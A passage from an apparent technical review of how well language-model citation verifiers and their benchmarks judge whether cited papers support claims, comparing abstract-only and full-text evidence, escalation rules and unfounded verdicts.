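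The difference affects what a verifier should do next. If the invented trial's abstract never mentions strokes, a claim that the drug prevents them is NEI in SciFact's sense, and the verifier should read the rest of the paper. If the abstract reports a slight reduction in strokes that could be due to chance, the claim is NEI in the other sense, and the verifier may already have enough evidence to conclude that the citing author overstated the result.

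### How recent models score

Sadeghi and colleagues tested four models on SCitance using only abstracts. The first two columns of scores are micro-F1 on the test set, which has 91 sentences, or 74 without the NEI ones. The last column comes from the rest of the dataset, which has 163 NEI sentences.

| Model | Without NEI sentences | With NEI sentences | NEI sentences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
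| GPT-4 | 91.9 | 82.2 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 | 74.4 | 61% |

All four models did well when choosing only between "supports" and "contradicts", but lost about 10 to 13 points when "not enough information" (NEI) was also an option. GPT-4, by far the oldest, came first overall, but its lead over GPT-5.4 was only about seven sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same as GPT-4 overall but was much worse at recognising abstracts that neither support nor contradict a claim.

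In the most recent results, Mocan and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra the evidence that annotators had marked. It got 91% of SciFact verdicts and 78% of SCitance verdicts right when "partially supported" counted as "supported". When "partially supported" counted as "not enough information" instead, the same answers were 65% and 60% correct. How a benchmark treats partial support can therefore matter more than which model is tested. Mocan and colleagues warn that their results aren't directly comparable with published scores on these datasets.

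On PubMedFact1k, Vinod and Erk report a macro-F1 of 71.2 for OpenAI's o1 and 68.5 for GPT-5 Mini. Newer models may do better on all of these tests, although SCitance's inherited labels probably limit how high a careful model can score.

### When the right verdict counts as wrong

Suppose the invented trial were added to SciFact with the claim that doctors adjusted the dose every two weeks. An annotator who sees only the abstract, which doesn't mention dosing, would correctly choose NEI. A verifier that opens the paper and finds the schedule in the methods section would return "supports", and the benchmark would score that as wrong even though it is the right answer about the citation.

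The claim that pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients leads to the opposite error. An annotator who reads only the abstract would probably label it "supports". The benchmark would then penalise a verifier that finds the true figure of 4 mmHg in the full text and returns "contradicts", and reward one that stops at the abstract and wrongly returns "supports".

This may have happened in practice. Sadeghi and colleagues' system checks the full text when the abstract yields NEI, as it did for 30 of the 91 SCitance test sentences. In seven of those cases, the full-text verdict disagreed with the label, which Sadeghi and colleagues attribute to noise from poor retrieval or misread evidence. Some of the seven are probably real mistakes, but the labels describe only the abstracts, so the scoring can't separate mistakes from cases where the system found evidence the annotators never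 saw. Someone would have to read the seven papers to find out.

### What a good score doesn't cover

A verifier could do very well on SciFact or SCitance and still be untested on several things that a citation checker needs:

- Claims about methods. SciFact's annotators skipped sentences that didn't state a finding, so a claim about a dosing schedule would rarely get in.
- Exact effect sizes. Most of SciFact's false claims reverse the direction of an effect. A verifier can reject "the drug raised blood pressure" without being able to tell 8 mmHg from 4 mmHg. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) identifies the lack of claims with numbers as a gap and offers a separate dataset of them.
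- Omitted caveats. If the abstract leaves out the 110 patients who didn't finish treatment, the annotator doesn't know about them either.
- Abstracts that misreport their papers. The answer key treats the abstract as correct, including any spin or wrong numbers.
- The decision to read more. NEI is a final answer in these benchmarks, so a verifier gets no credit for recognising that the methods section would probably settle the claim.

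Artificial errors are another weakness of these benchmarks. When real authors misreport a finding they cite, they seldom reverse it. More often they exaggerate it, drop a condition or apply it to the wrong group. Mocan and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are harder to judge. The model that got 91% of SciFact verdicts right got 72% right on Citation-Integrity, a full-text corpus that includes oversimplified and weakly supported citations. Part of the drop comes from labels that don't match the tool's verdicts. *SciCiteVal* (Liu, Zhou and Labbé, 2026) also pairs citations with full-text passages.

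### Whether the criticism is fair

One defence of these benchmarks is that they test reasoning over a given text and were never presented as measuring whether a whole paper supports a claim. This is largely true of SciFact. Wadden and colleagues define the task as labelling claim-abstract pairs and explain why they left out the rest of the paper. They also avoid saying whether a claim is true, which they think would require a systematic review by experts.

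The narrow design also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a verifier fails on a full paper, the cause could be a bad PDF conversion, a missed passage or poor reasoning. Supplying a short text largely rules out the first two. A verifier that can't tell from an abstract whether a drug raised or lowered blood pressure isn't ready for full papers, and SciFact is an easy way to check for this.

The defence is much weaker when researchers use the scores as evidence that a tool can check citations. Sadeghi and colleagues define their task as deciding whether the cited work supports the claim and recognise that the evidence may be outside the abstract, but they measure success against labels that came from abstracts. Their system scored higher than the abstract-only models, but we can't tell from those labels how often its full-text verdicts were right about the paper.

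A verifier that reasons well over abstracts may do worse on full papers, because it first has to find the relevant passage. In Mocan and colleagues' tests, gpt-5.6-terra found the marked evidence for 98% of claims in SciFact's abstracts but for 68% of citations in Citation-Integrity's full papers. Each test had only about 65 examples, and the citations were more complex than SciFact's short claims, so paper length may not explain the whole difference.

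## How much the full text improves the verdict

To measure how much the full text improves the verdict, researchers need citations whose accuracy has been judged against the whole paper. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) published the first such collection in biomedicine, the Citation-Integrity corpus, in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*. They chose 100 highly cited open-access articles and collected 3,063 citations to them. Five life-science students checked the citations against the full articles for accuracy and marked the sentences they based their judgments on.

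The students found errors in 39% of the citations, more than twice the average rate in medicine. About a third of these errors fall into a category the researchers added for citations so vague that a reader can't tell what the source should support.

### Retrieved sentences compared with the abstract

Sarol and colleagues trained a verifier to label each citation as accurate, not accurate or irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if the cited paper contains nothing related to it. They gave the verifier either the paper's title and abstract, the sentences from the paper that a search program ranked as closest to the citation sentence, or the sentences that the annotators had marked. The table gives the F1 score for each label and the two overall scores.

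| What the verifier read | Accurate | Not accurate | Irrelevant | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 5 retrieved sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 20 retrieved sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Sentences the annotators marked | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

With 20 retrieved sentences instead of the abstract, macro-F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Most of that gain came from irrelevant citations, where the score doubled. This makes sense, because an abstract can't show that the rest of a paper contains nothing on a subject. But only 7% of the citations in the corpus are irrelevant, so micro-F1, which counts every citation equally, rose by 0.03. The score for accurate citations didn't change.

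Even these gains are uncertain, since none of the differences from the abstract-only version was statistically significant. The scores are also low. A program that always answered "accurate" would have a micro-F1 of about 0.63 on the whole corpus, higher than the 0.59 in the table. GPT-4, given five retrieved sentences, reached 0.65, but it did so by accepting nearly every citation. It recognised 90% of the accurate citations and had an F1 of 0.09 for the inaccurate ones.

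The marked sentences seem to help far more, with a macro-F1 of 0.75, but part of that gain is probably an artefact. The annotators marked no evidence for irrelevant citations, so the verifier could have recognised these because no sentences were supplied. For the other two labels, the average F1 was 0.54 with the abstract, 0.56 with 20 retrieved sentences and 0.66 with the marked ones. The marked sentences still gave a clear improvement, which suggests that the search missed evidence. The 20 retrieved sentences included only 53% of those that the annotators had marked.

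The labels have weaknesses too. When pairs of annotators independently judged the same citations, agreement was only 0.31 on accuracy and 0.37 on which sentences were evidence. Sarol and colleagues had a second person check every citation, which must have helped, but some of the verifier's "errors" are probably cases where careful people would disagree. The corpus also leaves out citations whose evidence is in tables, figures or supplementary files, which the researchers call fairly common. Abstracts are least likely to settle those citations, so the corpus probably understates how much the full text adds.

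### How DeepSciVerify decides when to read on

A verifier doesn't have to search the full text of every paper. DeepSciVerify, the system from Sadeghi and colleagues, does so only when its verdict from the abstract is "not enough information" (NEI). The verdict from the full text then replaces the first one.

For that second verdict, the system downloads the paper and splits it into chunks. Another program converts the claim and each chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system compares each chunk's list with the claim's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and keeps at most two chunks with a similarity of at least 0.5. A second language model then reads those chunks and the abstract and gives the verdict.

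Sadeghi and colleagues give the chunk size as 5,000 tokens in their main text but as 3,000 characters, or only about 750 tokens, in their appendix. The difference matters a lot because two chunks could cover most of a short paper at the larger size but only a few paragraphs at the smaller one.

The model that reads the abstract effectively determines which papers the system opens, so the kinds of errors it makes matter as much as its accuracy. Sadeghi and colleagues tested four models on 565 citation sentences from SCitance, whose labels describe abstracts. GPT-4 was the most even across the three labels, recognising 81% of the supported sentences and 86% of the contradicted ones. GPT-5.4 was the best at recognising NEI, but it labelled 33% of the supported sentences NEI and recognised only 62%. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 29% of the supported sentences NEI and recognised 83% of the contradicted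 ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to make the opposite error. It correctly labelled 81% of the supported sentences and 90% of the contradicted ones, but it labelled 34% of the NEI sentences "supports".

Under this escalation rule, if GPT-5.4 is too cautious about a supported claim, the system opens a paper it didn't need, but the second model can still get the answer right. If Claude wrongly accepts a claim, the system stops without checking the full text. Out of 100 claims that the abstract doesn't settle, GPT-5.4 would send about 81 on to the full text and Claude about 56. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore chose GPT-5.4 to read the abstracts and GPT-4 to read the passages. This was sensible, even though GPT-5.4 had one of the two lowest scores on abstracts alone.

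*VERIRAG* (2025) uses a different rule. Its model reads short extracts from several papers, forms a first verdict, and requests a paper's full text only if the extracts suggest that the paper contains the missing evidence. This could avoid pointless downloads, but it works only when the extracts point to that evidence, so neither rule would lead to checking the invented trial's 8 mmHg claim against the full text.

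Fetching the full text only after an NEI verdict would also save just a few minutes per manuscript. In Sadeghi and colleagues' tests, finding and downloading a full text took 12.5 seconds on average, though one in twenty took almost a minute or longer. At that average, fetching all 40 references in a manuscript would take a little over eight minutes, compared with just under three if only a third of them needed it. Mocan and colleagues' tool has a language model read the full text for every claim whose source it can open, and it takes a median of 11 minutes per manuscript. That seems a reasonable wait for a journal or peer reviewer, because the claims that an abstract appears to support get checked too.

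### What a gain of four cases shows

On SCitance's test set, DeepSciVerify scored 86.7 micro-F1, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4 with abstracts alone. Sadeghi and colleagues also gave each of the four models access to full-text passages when its own verdict on the abstract was NEI.

| System | Abstract only | With full text after NEI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 | 75.8 |
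| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| DeepSciVerify (GPT-5.4, then GPT-4) | – | 86.7 |

The test set has only 91 sentences, so a few answers change the scores a lot. The gain from 82.2 to 86.7 amounts to about four more right answers, from 74 to 78 out of 90. With so few cases, each score has a margin of error of roughly seven points in either direction.

GPT-4 scored lower with the full text, but it seems to have answered the same number correctly both times. The lower score, 81.3, is what 74 right answers out of 91 would give, so the researchers probably divided by a slightly different total. Either way, the full text didn't help GPT-4.

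The table also casts doubt on Sadeghi and colleagues' explanation that full text works best when a system uses it selectively. By their description, the single models in the right-hand column also used the full text only after an NEI verdict. DeepSciVerify differs from them in using two models. GPT-5.4 gained about five cases when it could read passages itself, and about seven more when GPT-4 read them instead.

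Some of that improvement may have little to do with the full text. DeepSciVerify settled 61 of the 91 sentences (67%) from the abstract and escalated the other 30. In 13 of those 30, the second stage replaced NEI with the right verdict, "supports" or "contradicts". But annotators gave SCitance sentences those labels only when they found the evidence in the abstract. GPT-5.4 had evidently missed that evidence or rated it too weak, and GPT-4 then received the same abstract along with the passages. Testing whether the passages helped would require giving GPT-4 the abstract alone, and Sadeghi and colleagues don't report doing so.

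When GPT-5.4 picked the relevant passages itself, the system scored 83.3, three cases fewer than when a similarity search picked them. The choice of passages therefore seems to matter somewhat, but three cases are too few to be sure.

The errors are just as hard to interpret. Sadeghi and colleagues don't list the labels of the seven escalated cases in which the second verdict disagreed with the benchmark, but at least four must have had the label NEI. Of the 17 NEI sentences in the test set, nine correctly stayed NEI after escalation. The first stage made only four errors, which can account for at most four of the other eight. Sadeghi and colleagues describe all seven as new errors, which would mean that all seven had the label NEI.

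Even when the benchmark labels a claim NEI (not enough information), the full-text verdict could still be right about the paper. DeepSciVerify got 79 of the 91 verdicts right by the benchmark's count. If all seven disputed verdicts were right about their papers, it would have gotten 86 right.

The 57 first-stage verdicts that match the labels could also include false support that the annotators, who also read only abstracts, missed. The test therefore can't show how often the system returns false support.

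### The same models with two kinds of labels

There is better evidence that the labels matter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,182 SciFact examples, labelled from abstracts, and 222 citations from general science journals, labelled from the cited papers. They gave each model the abstract alone, and then the abstract plus the ten sentences from the full text that most resembled it. The table shows how many of the 14 combinations of model and training or prompting method had a different macro-F1 with the extra sentences.

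| Labels | Improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on abstracts (SciFact) | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Based on cited papers (journal citations) | 11 | 0 | 3 |

When labels are based on abstracts, as in SciFact, extra text can do little except distract a model or lead it to evidence the annotators never saw. The same kind of text usually helped when the labels were based on the papers, so a developer who tested only on SciFact would probably conclude that reading more of the paper doesn't help.

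Most of the gains on the journal citations were small, though, between one and five points on a scale of 100. The highest macro-F1 was only 53. No combination had an F1 above 30 for the citations that misreport their source, which are the ones a checker most needs to find. (This group includes citations that the original annotators had called partially substantiated, so many of the errors were subtle.)

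How Huang and colleagues chose the extra text made a bigger difference than adding it. They tried several methods with one model, Qwen-Plus, on the journal citations:

| What the model read | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Abstract | 35.9 |
| Abstract and 10 sentences similar to the abstract | 38.1 |
| Abstract and 10 sentences similar to the citation sentence | 38.1 |
| The whole paper | 35.1 |
| Passages from a combined keyword and meaning search | 41.8 |
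| Passages from a search using invented evidence | 43.3 |

Using the whole paper worked no better than using the abstract, even though the paper contains everything in the other rows. The best method had a language model invent evidence that would support or refute the claim, then searched the paper for real passages resembling the invented evidence or the claim itself.

Searching for a refutation seems especially useful for citation checking. A search for text similar to "pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients" will easily find the sentence reporting 8 mmHg. A search for an invented refutation, such as "the reduction was smaller when the analysis included every patient", has a better chance of finding the 4 mmHg result. With only 222 citations, this method's advantage over the combined search could be chance, but it beats the abstract by more than seven points.

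### Why weaker models did worse with full texts

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 language models on a related task. Each of their 284 questions asks how a treatment compares with an alternative on some outcome, such as whether it leads to more strokes, fewer or about the same number. The model reads the studies that a Cochrane review relied on, and the right answer is the review's conclusion. In one condition the model received only the studies' abstracts, and in the other it received every full text the researchers had.

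The best models usually did better with full texts. DeepSeek R1, for example, gained 4.8 percentage points. But most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, and HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a model with extra medical training, scored 24.8 points higher with abstracts than with full texts.

Long inputs are the likely cause. A full text can be more than ten times as long as its abstract, and HuatuoGPT-o1 70B could take in only 16,000 tokens, so it had to process longer material in pieces. It also often failed to give its answer in the required format, which counted as a wrong answer, so some of the 24.8 points may reflect bad formatting instead of bad reading. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones handle long documents better. But the result is still a reason for caution about checking thousands of citations with a small, cheap model.

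The measured gain for strong models is probably too low. Polzak and colleagues had full texts for only about a third of the studies, so for the rest, the models read the same text in both conditions. They also removed questions that the available text couldn't answer, most often because an abstract left out the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. This was necessary for a fair test of reasoning, but it removed many of the questions for which a full text would have made the most difference.

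### More errors found, and more false alarms

A verifier with the full text can still miss most of the errors. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a study for the Peer Review Congress (a conference on research publishing), Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tried two ways of using the full text to check citations from the Citation-Integrity corpus. The first put the entire article into the prompt, together with the paragraph containing the citation. The second isolated the citation sentence, found the relevant sentences in the article and then judged the citation, as a person might. To find the relevant sentences, a search program retrieved 50 and a second program narrowed them to five.

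Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the study, had an accuracy of 69% both with the whole article in the prompt and with the three-step method, which gave it five sentences selected from the article. But it found more of the 220 erroneous citations with the five sentences (113, or 51%) than with the whole article (55, or 25%).

The three-step method found 58 more errors with the same overall accuracy, so it must have wrongly flagged about 58 more sound citations. An editor might accept that if a person reviews every flag, though an author whose correct citation is flagged might not.

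The researchers then ran the three-step method on 2,898 citations to the 100 most cited articles in an open-access collection, and the program flagged 34% of them. The true error rate could be quite different, because the program misses half of the errors and flags many sound citations.

This study shows that having the right paper and using it well are separate problems. It doesn't show what the full text added, because neither method was compared with an abstract-only version.

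### Claims that the paper partly supports

When a verifier reads beyond the abstract, it often finds a condition or exception that makes the claim overstated but not false. None of the labels "supports", "contradicts" and NEI describes such a case well. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) therefore uses four verdicts: supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. In one example, the claim is that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in the risk of cardiovascular disease, while the source reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies, with varying results. The verdict would be "partially supported", and the writer could fix the claim by adding the missing qualification.

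In the invented trial, the claim that the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg would fit this category once the verifier had read the full text, because the figure is correct only for people who completed treatment.

SemanticCite searches the full text by both meaning and keywords, keeps the three best passages of about 500 characters each, and has a language model compare them with the claim. Haan trained small models for this on 1,111 citations from eight disciplines. The best model chose the right verdict in 66% of 112 test cases. It scored 84% on a second measure that gives partial credit for a neighbouring verdict, so most of its mistakes were near misses, such as "supported" for "partially supported".

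These scores don't measure whether the system finds the right passages, because GPT-4.1 produced the "correct" verdicts from passages that a search had already selected. If the search missed the sentence with the 4 mmHg result, GPT-4.1 and the model under test would both judge the claim without it and would probably agree. Haan recognises that human annotations are needed. He also calls the lack of full texts the main obstacle to higher accuracy, since the system falls back on the abstract when it can't get the paper. This is plausible, but he doesn't report separate results for claims checked against abstracts alone.

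A verdict of partial support can also make a verifier too strict. In a test on eight manuscripts, Mocan and colleagues' tool, which has a similar verdict, chose "partially supported" for 25 of 118 citations that a human annotator considered fully supported. Reviewers who tried the tool complained that small differences in terminology often triggered this verdict, and one would have changed about a third of the "partially supported" verdicts to "supported". Full texts contain so many qualifications that a strict verifier can nearly always find one that the citing author left out. The omission matters only if it changes what a reader would believe, and judging that takes some knowledge of the field.

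### When finding the passage becomes the bottleneck

Koneru and colleagues measured separately how well models find evidence in a paper and how well they use it. The models started with a finding from the abstract of a social science paper and had to extract the matching hypothesis from the body, then the statistical evidence for it. The table shows the average F1 of four models, depending on the text they received.

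| Text the model received | Hypothesis | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole body of the paper | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Five paragraphs from the best search | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The paragraph that experts had marked | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Finding the right paragraph was clearly a large part of the problem, since both scores rose by 0.23 when the models no longer had to search. Yet even when given the right paragraph, the models recovered only about half of the statistical details. Some of the missing details may have been in tables, which the researchers had removed. In other cases, a model probably copied the wrong number or reported a similar result for a different group. With the invented trial, a verifier could likewise find the right paragraph but confuse the 8 mmHg result with the 4 mmHg one.

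A search that returns too little text can also make results worse. For statistical evidence, a basic search that returned five paragraphs had an F1 of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the whole paper. It needed 20 paragraphs to match the whole paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models at extracting statistics from a whole paper, scored 0.35 with the whole paper but 0.30 with the best search. Better models may therefore need less help with searching.

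Mocan and colleagues' results provide some support for this. They replaced their search programs with a single request to a newer model, gpt-5.6-terra, which read the whole paper, picked out the evidence and gave a verdict. On Citation-Integrity, it found the annotators' evidence for 68% of citations, almost the same as their best search program (69%). Both figures may be too low, because annotators often disagree about which sentences are the evidence, and a passage that nobody marked might serve just as well.

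Missed passages still led to wrong verdicts. When Mocan and colleagues gave gpt-5.6-terra the marked passages for 100 citations, 72–73% of its verdicts were right. When they gave it the three passages that their own search ranked highest, this fell to 59–64%, depending on how much reasoning effort they allowed. A perfect search would therefore raise accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. Switching from GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller and cheaper model, to gpt-5.6-terra helped about as much, since GPT-5.4-nano got 59–65% right with the marked passages.

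The full text can improve a verdict only if the verifier can open it. Mocan and colleagues' tool found full texts for 86% of the references in computer science papers, but for only 35% of those in biomedical papers. At that rate, most verdicts on biomedical references would still be based on abstracts, even if the verifier read every available full text perfectly.

When a verifier can open the full paper, how much it gains depends on the claim. If the abstract already confirms a claim about the main finding, reading the rest mostly adds chances to get confused. Checking a claim about methods often requires the full text, but perhaps only one sentence of it. Opening the paper only when the abstract leads to an NEI verdict misses claims like the 8 mmHg one, so a safer rule would also open it whenever a claim contains a number or specifies which patients it covers.

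An NEI verdict needs care at this stage too, because the search may have returned the wrong passages. A verifier that hasn't read the whole paper should report which passages it read.

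## Verdicts given without the deciding evidence

Verifiers often give a definite verdict on a claim when the text they have read doesn't settle it. In the abstract-only test by Sadeghi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" for 34% of the claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI). The abstracts for these claims were silent, meaning that they contained nothing to settle the claim, regardless of what the rest of the paper contained. Unlike the misleading abstracts described earlier, a silent abstract has no sentence that seems to confirm the claim, so something else must have led the model to answer "supports".

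### Where an unfounded "supports" comes from

Sometimes the verifier mistakes a shared topic for support. The claim that dizziness was twice as common on the drug is about the same drug and patients as the invented trial's abstract, but the abstract contains nothing about dizziness.

*NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (Li, Li and Wan, 2026) describes a system for a competition that gives such cases their own label, "topical match". One claim transferred a training method from one kind of machine-learning system to another, and it shared so many words with the cited paper that the system confidently labelled it "supported". One of the system's models made this mistake on only 12 of 376 topical matches, or about 3%. That model had trained on claims of the same kind, possibly about the same papers, and it read passages from the full text, so a general-purpose model reading only an abstract will probably do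 worse.

A verifier can also overlook a number or a qualifier. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one is as strong as the passage allows and the other is slightly stronger. For example, one passage gives the average number of people infected by each Ebola patient as 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gives it as 2.0.

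The researchers asked four recent language models whether the passage supported each claim. The models failed to rate the justified claim above the exaggerated one in 47.2% of cases. Asking them whether the evidence was strong enough for the claim's wording reduced this to 24.5%. They had the least trouble with claims that turned an association into a cause, and more trouble with numbers, dates and words such as "may".

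The 47.2% is not a rate of false support, because the researchers chose passages where exaggeration was possible and also counted a failure when a model rejected both claims. But the test resembles abstract-only checking. In both, the verifier has one short text and has to notice what it doesn't cover. If a citing author turned the trial's "8 mmHg at 12 weeks" into "a lasting fall of 8 mmHg", a verifier could match the number and overlook the unsupported word "lasting".

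The third source is what the model remembers from training. Language models learn many facts this way and can judge some claims without reading anything. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), every model tested beat chance on three fact-checking datasets when given only the claims. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 out of 100 on a set of real-world claims when given no evidence, while Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, scored 72.0 with a search.

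Models also fall back on memory when they are given evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, over several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information" (NEI). Many models kept their verdict and cited an unrelated sentence or none at all. Some of the remaining sentences may have contained real evidence, so not every unchanged verdict was necessarily a mistake.

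### What happened when researchers withheld the evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give a verdict without the evidence they need. The study used 300 claims about general subjects, such as politics and crime, that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, a model received a packet of passages, usually eight. The normal packet included the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected. A second packet contained only passages written for other claims, chosen because they shared words with the claim being checked. The model was instructed to use only the packet and not to fill gaps from memory.

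With the second packet, the systems should nearly always have declined to decide. The table shows how often each of the four decided anyway. Two were single models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The other two were panels in which models proposed quotations for and against the claim, a program checked that the quotations were real, and an auditor model judged what each one showed.

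| System | Verdicts on 300 claims | "Refuted" | "Supported" | Matched the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion judge | 43 | 32 | 11 | 27 (63%) |
| 27-billion judge | 21 | 14 | 7 | 17 (81%) |
| Panel with a 9-billion auditor | 38 | 25 | 13 | 28 (74%) |
| Panel with a 27-billion auditor | 25 | 18 | 7 | 19 (76%) |

The models may have remembered some of the answers, and some of the substitute passages may have been relevant by chance. The study can't separate these explanations.

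Checking that quotations were real didn't prevent the problem. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the substitute passages named a prank website called React 365. The panel with the smaller auditor quoted that passage accurately and ruled that it refuted the claim, though the passage was about an unrelated news story.

These rates can't be applied directly to abstracts. The 9-billion-parameter judge wrongly found support for only 11 of 300 claims, or about 4%, compared with 34% for Claude. One likely reason is that the substitute passages came from other claims, while an abstract comes from the cited paper and has much more in common with the claim. The rate for abstracts is therefore probably above 4%. But the models also differed, and Pavlíček and colleagues ran theirs compressed and with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

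The balance between "refuted" and "supported" may also change when a model checks real citations. About three in five claims in the original dataset are false, so a model that guesses from general knowledge will often answer "refuted". Most citations are sound, so a model that guesses the same way about them would answer "supported" more often. A model can also give unfounded refutations by treating missing evidence as contrary evidence. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a rule against this, with three worked examples.

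### Why a right answer without evidence is still a failure

These verdicts are failures even if most of them were right, because a citation check has to establish whether the cited source supports the claim. A remembered answer can still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true.

Suppose an author writes that smoking causes lung cancer and cites the invented blood-pressure trial by mistake. A verifier that answers from memory returns "supports" because the claim is true. It would return the same verdict for any other paper, so the verdict contains no information about the citation.

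Memory is also least useful for the claims that most need checking. A model is likely to remember a famous result, but not the dosing schedule of an obscure trial or anything published after its training. It can also learn a mistake that many papers have repeated. If 20 papers wrongly reported that the trial's 8 mmHg figure covered all randomised patients, a model trained on them might learn the error and use it to approve a 21st paper that repeats it.

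A second program may not catch these verdicts. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed the key facts in passages that models were using to answer questions. Some answers still gave the original fact, evidently from memory, and cited a passage that no longer contained it. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement could barely tell these answers from properly sourced ones (its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing), and on average it gave the remembered answers higher support scores. Only 35 of the cited answers in this test came from memory, and a stronger checker might do better.

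### Trusting an incomplete record

A verifier with only a bibliographic record can't judge most claims, but it may use the record to check whether a cited document is still current. If the index doesn't list a retraction, however, a verifier that trusts the index will approve the retracted paper.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied a similar problem with the numbered documents that specify how the internet works. Later documents often replace earlier ones, and the publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. The researchers gave four language models answers that cited replaced documents, with the title, date and abstract of each document and its successor. They removed any sentence stating the replacement from the abstracts, so the models had to infer it.

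In one version of the test, the models also received a line from a record that was missing half the replacements, so it wrongly listed 24 of the 48 replaced documents as in force. Another version added a warning that the record was incomplete. To measure false alarms, the researchers used 48 older documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced.

| Model | Caught of 24, texts alone | With incomplete record | With record and warning | False alarms of 48, texts alone | With incomplete record | With record and warning |
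|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

All four models caught fewer replaced documents with the record than without it, although they had the same texts both times. In nearly all the misses, the model passed the answer without comment. Detection also fell when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true.

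The warning restored most of the catches for three models, but their false alarms returned too. The models seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. Gemma recovered only 5 of its 13 catches. Labelling the record an unverified note had similar effects.

The reply format may partly explain why the models didn't report that the record and the texts disagreed. When the researchers added an option for reporting this, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 documents, but the other three models rarely or never did.

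The result applies most directly to checks of whether a paper is retracted or out of date, though nobody has shown that models treat journal indexes the same way. It applies less directly to abstracts. A warning that an abstract leaves out most of the paper might make a verifier more careful, but Shah and colleagues' models had other texts to use instead. If a verifier has only an abstract that doesn't address the claim, a warning can at most change its verdict from "supports" to NEI. The warning would probably also change the verdict to NEI on some claims that the abstract does settle.

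### How much false support this could produce

A rough calculation shows how many wrong verdicts silent abstracts might cause. It covers 1,000 claims, each with one citation, and starts from three assumptions:

- 370 of the abstracts are silent, the same share as in SciFact.
- The verifier calls 34% of those claims supported, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.
- Four fifths of those claims are true of the full paper. This is a guess, close to the average accuracy of quotations in medicine.

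The verifier then returns "supports" without evidence for about 126 claims. The full paper supports about 101 of these but not the other 25.

The output does not distinguish the 25 from the 101, or either group from the verdicts backed by evidence. If the other 630 abstracts all support their claims and the verifier correctly labels 81% of them, as Claude did, it returns "supports" 636 times in total. About one in five of those verdicts has no evidence behind it, and about one in 25 is false support.

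The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | "Supports" without evidence | False support |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 126 | 25 |
| Half of all abstracts are silent | 170 | 34 |
| The verifier is GPT-5.4, which recognised 81% of NEI claims | At most 70 | At most 14 |
| The verifier errs as rarely as the 9-billion judge (11 in 300) | 14 | 3 |
| 17% of all citations are wrong, and all of those have silent abstracts | 126 | 58 |

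The results range from 3 to 58, so the calculation gives only an order of magnitude. They depend heavily on the choice of verifier and on the share of false claims among those that the abstract doesn't cover. The last row is a worst case for that share, because some wrong citations contradict the abstract or misuse something in it.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier accepts true and false claims equally often when the abstract lacks the deciding evidence. If the verifier remembers some of the facts, it will accept more of the true claims, and 25 is too high. If the false claims are mostly exaggerations that share many words with the abstract, 25 could be too low. These figures don't include false support from misleading abstracts, which would add to them.

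### The cost of caution

A more cautious verifier would give fewer of these verdicts, but it would also flag more citations that are sound and need no review. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of citations in American court documents, describes the same trade-off between false alarms, which add to reviewers' work, and missed errors, which give false reassurance.

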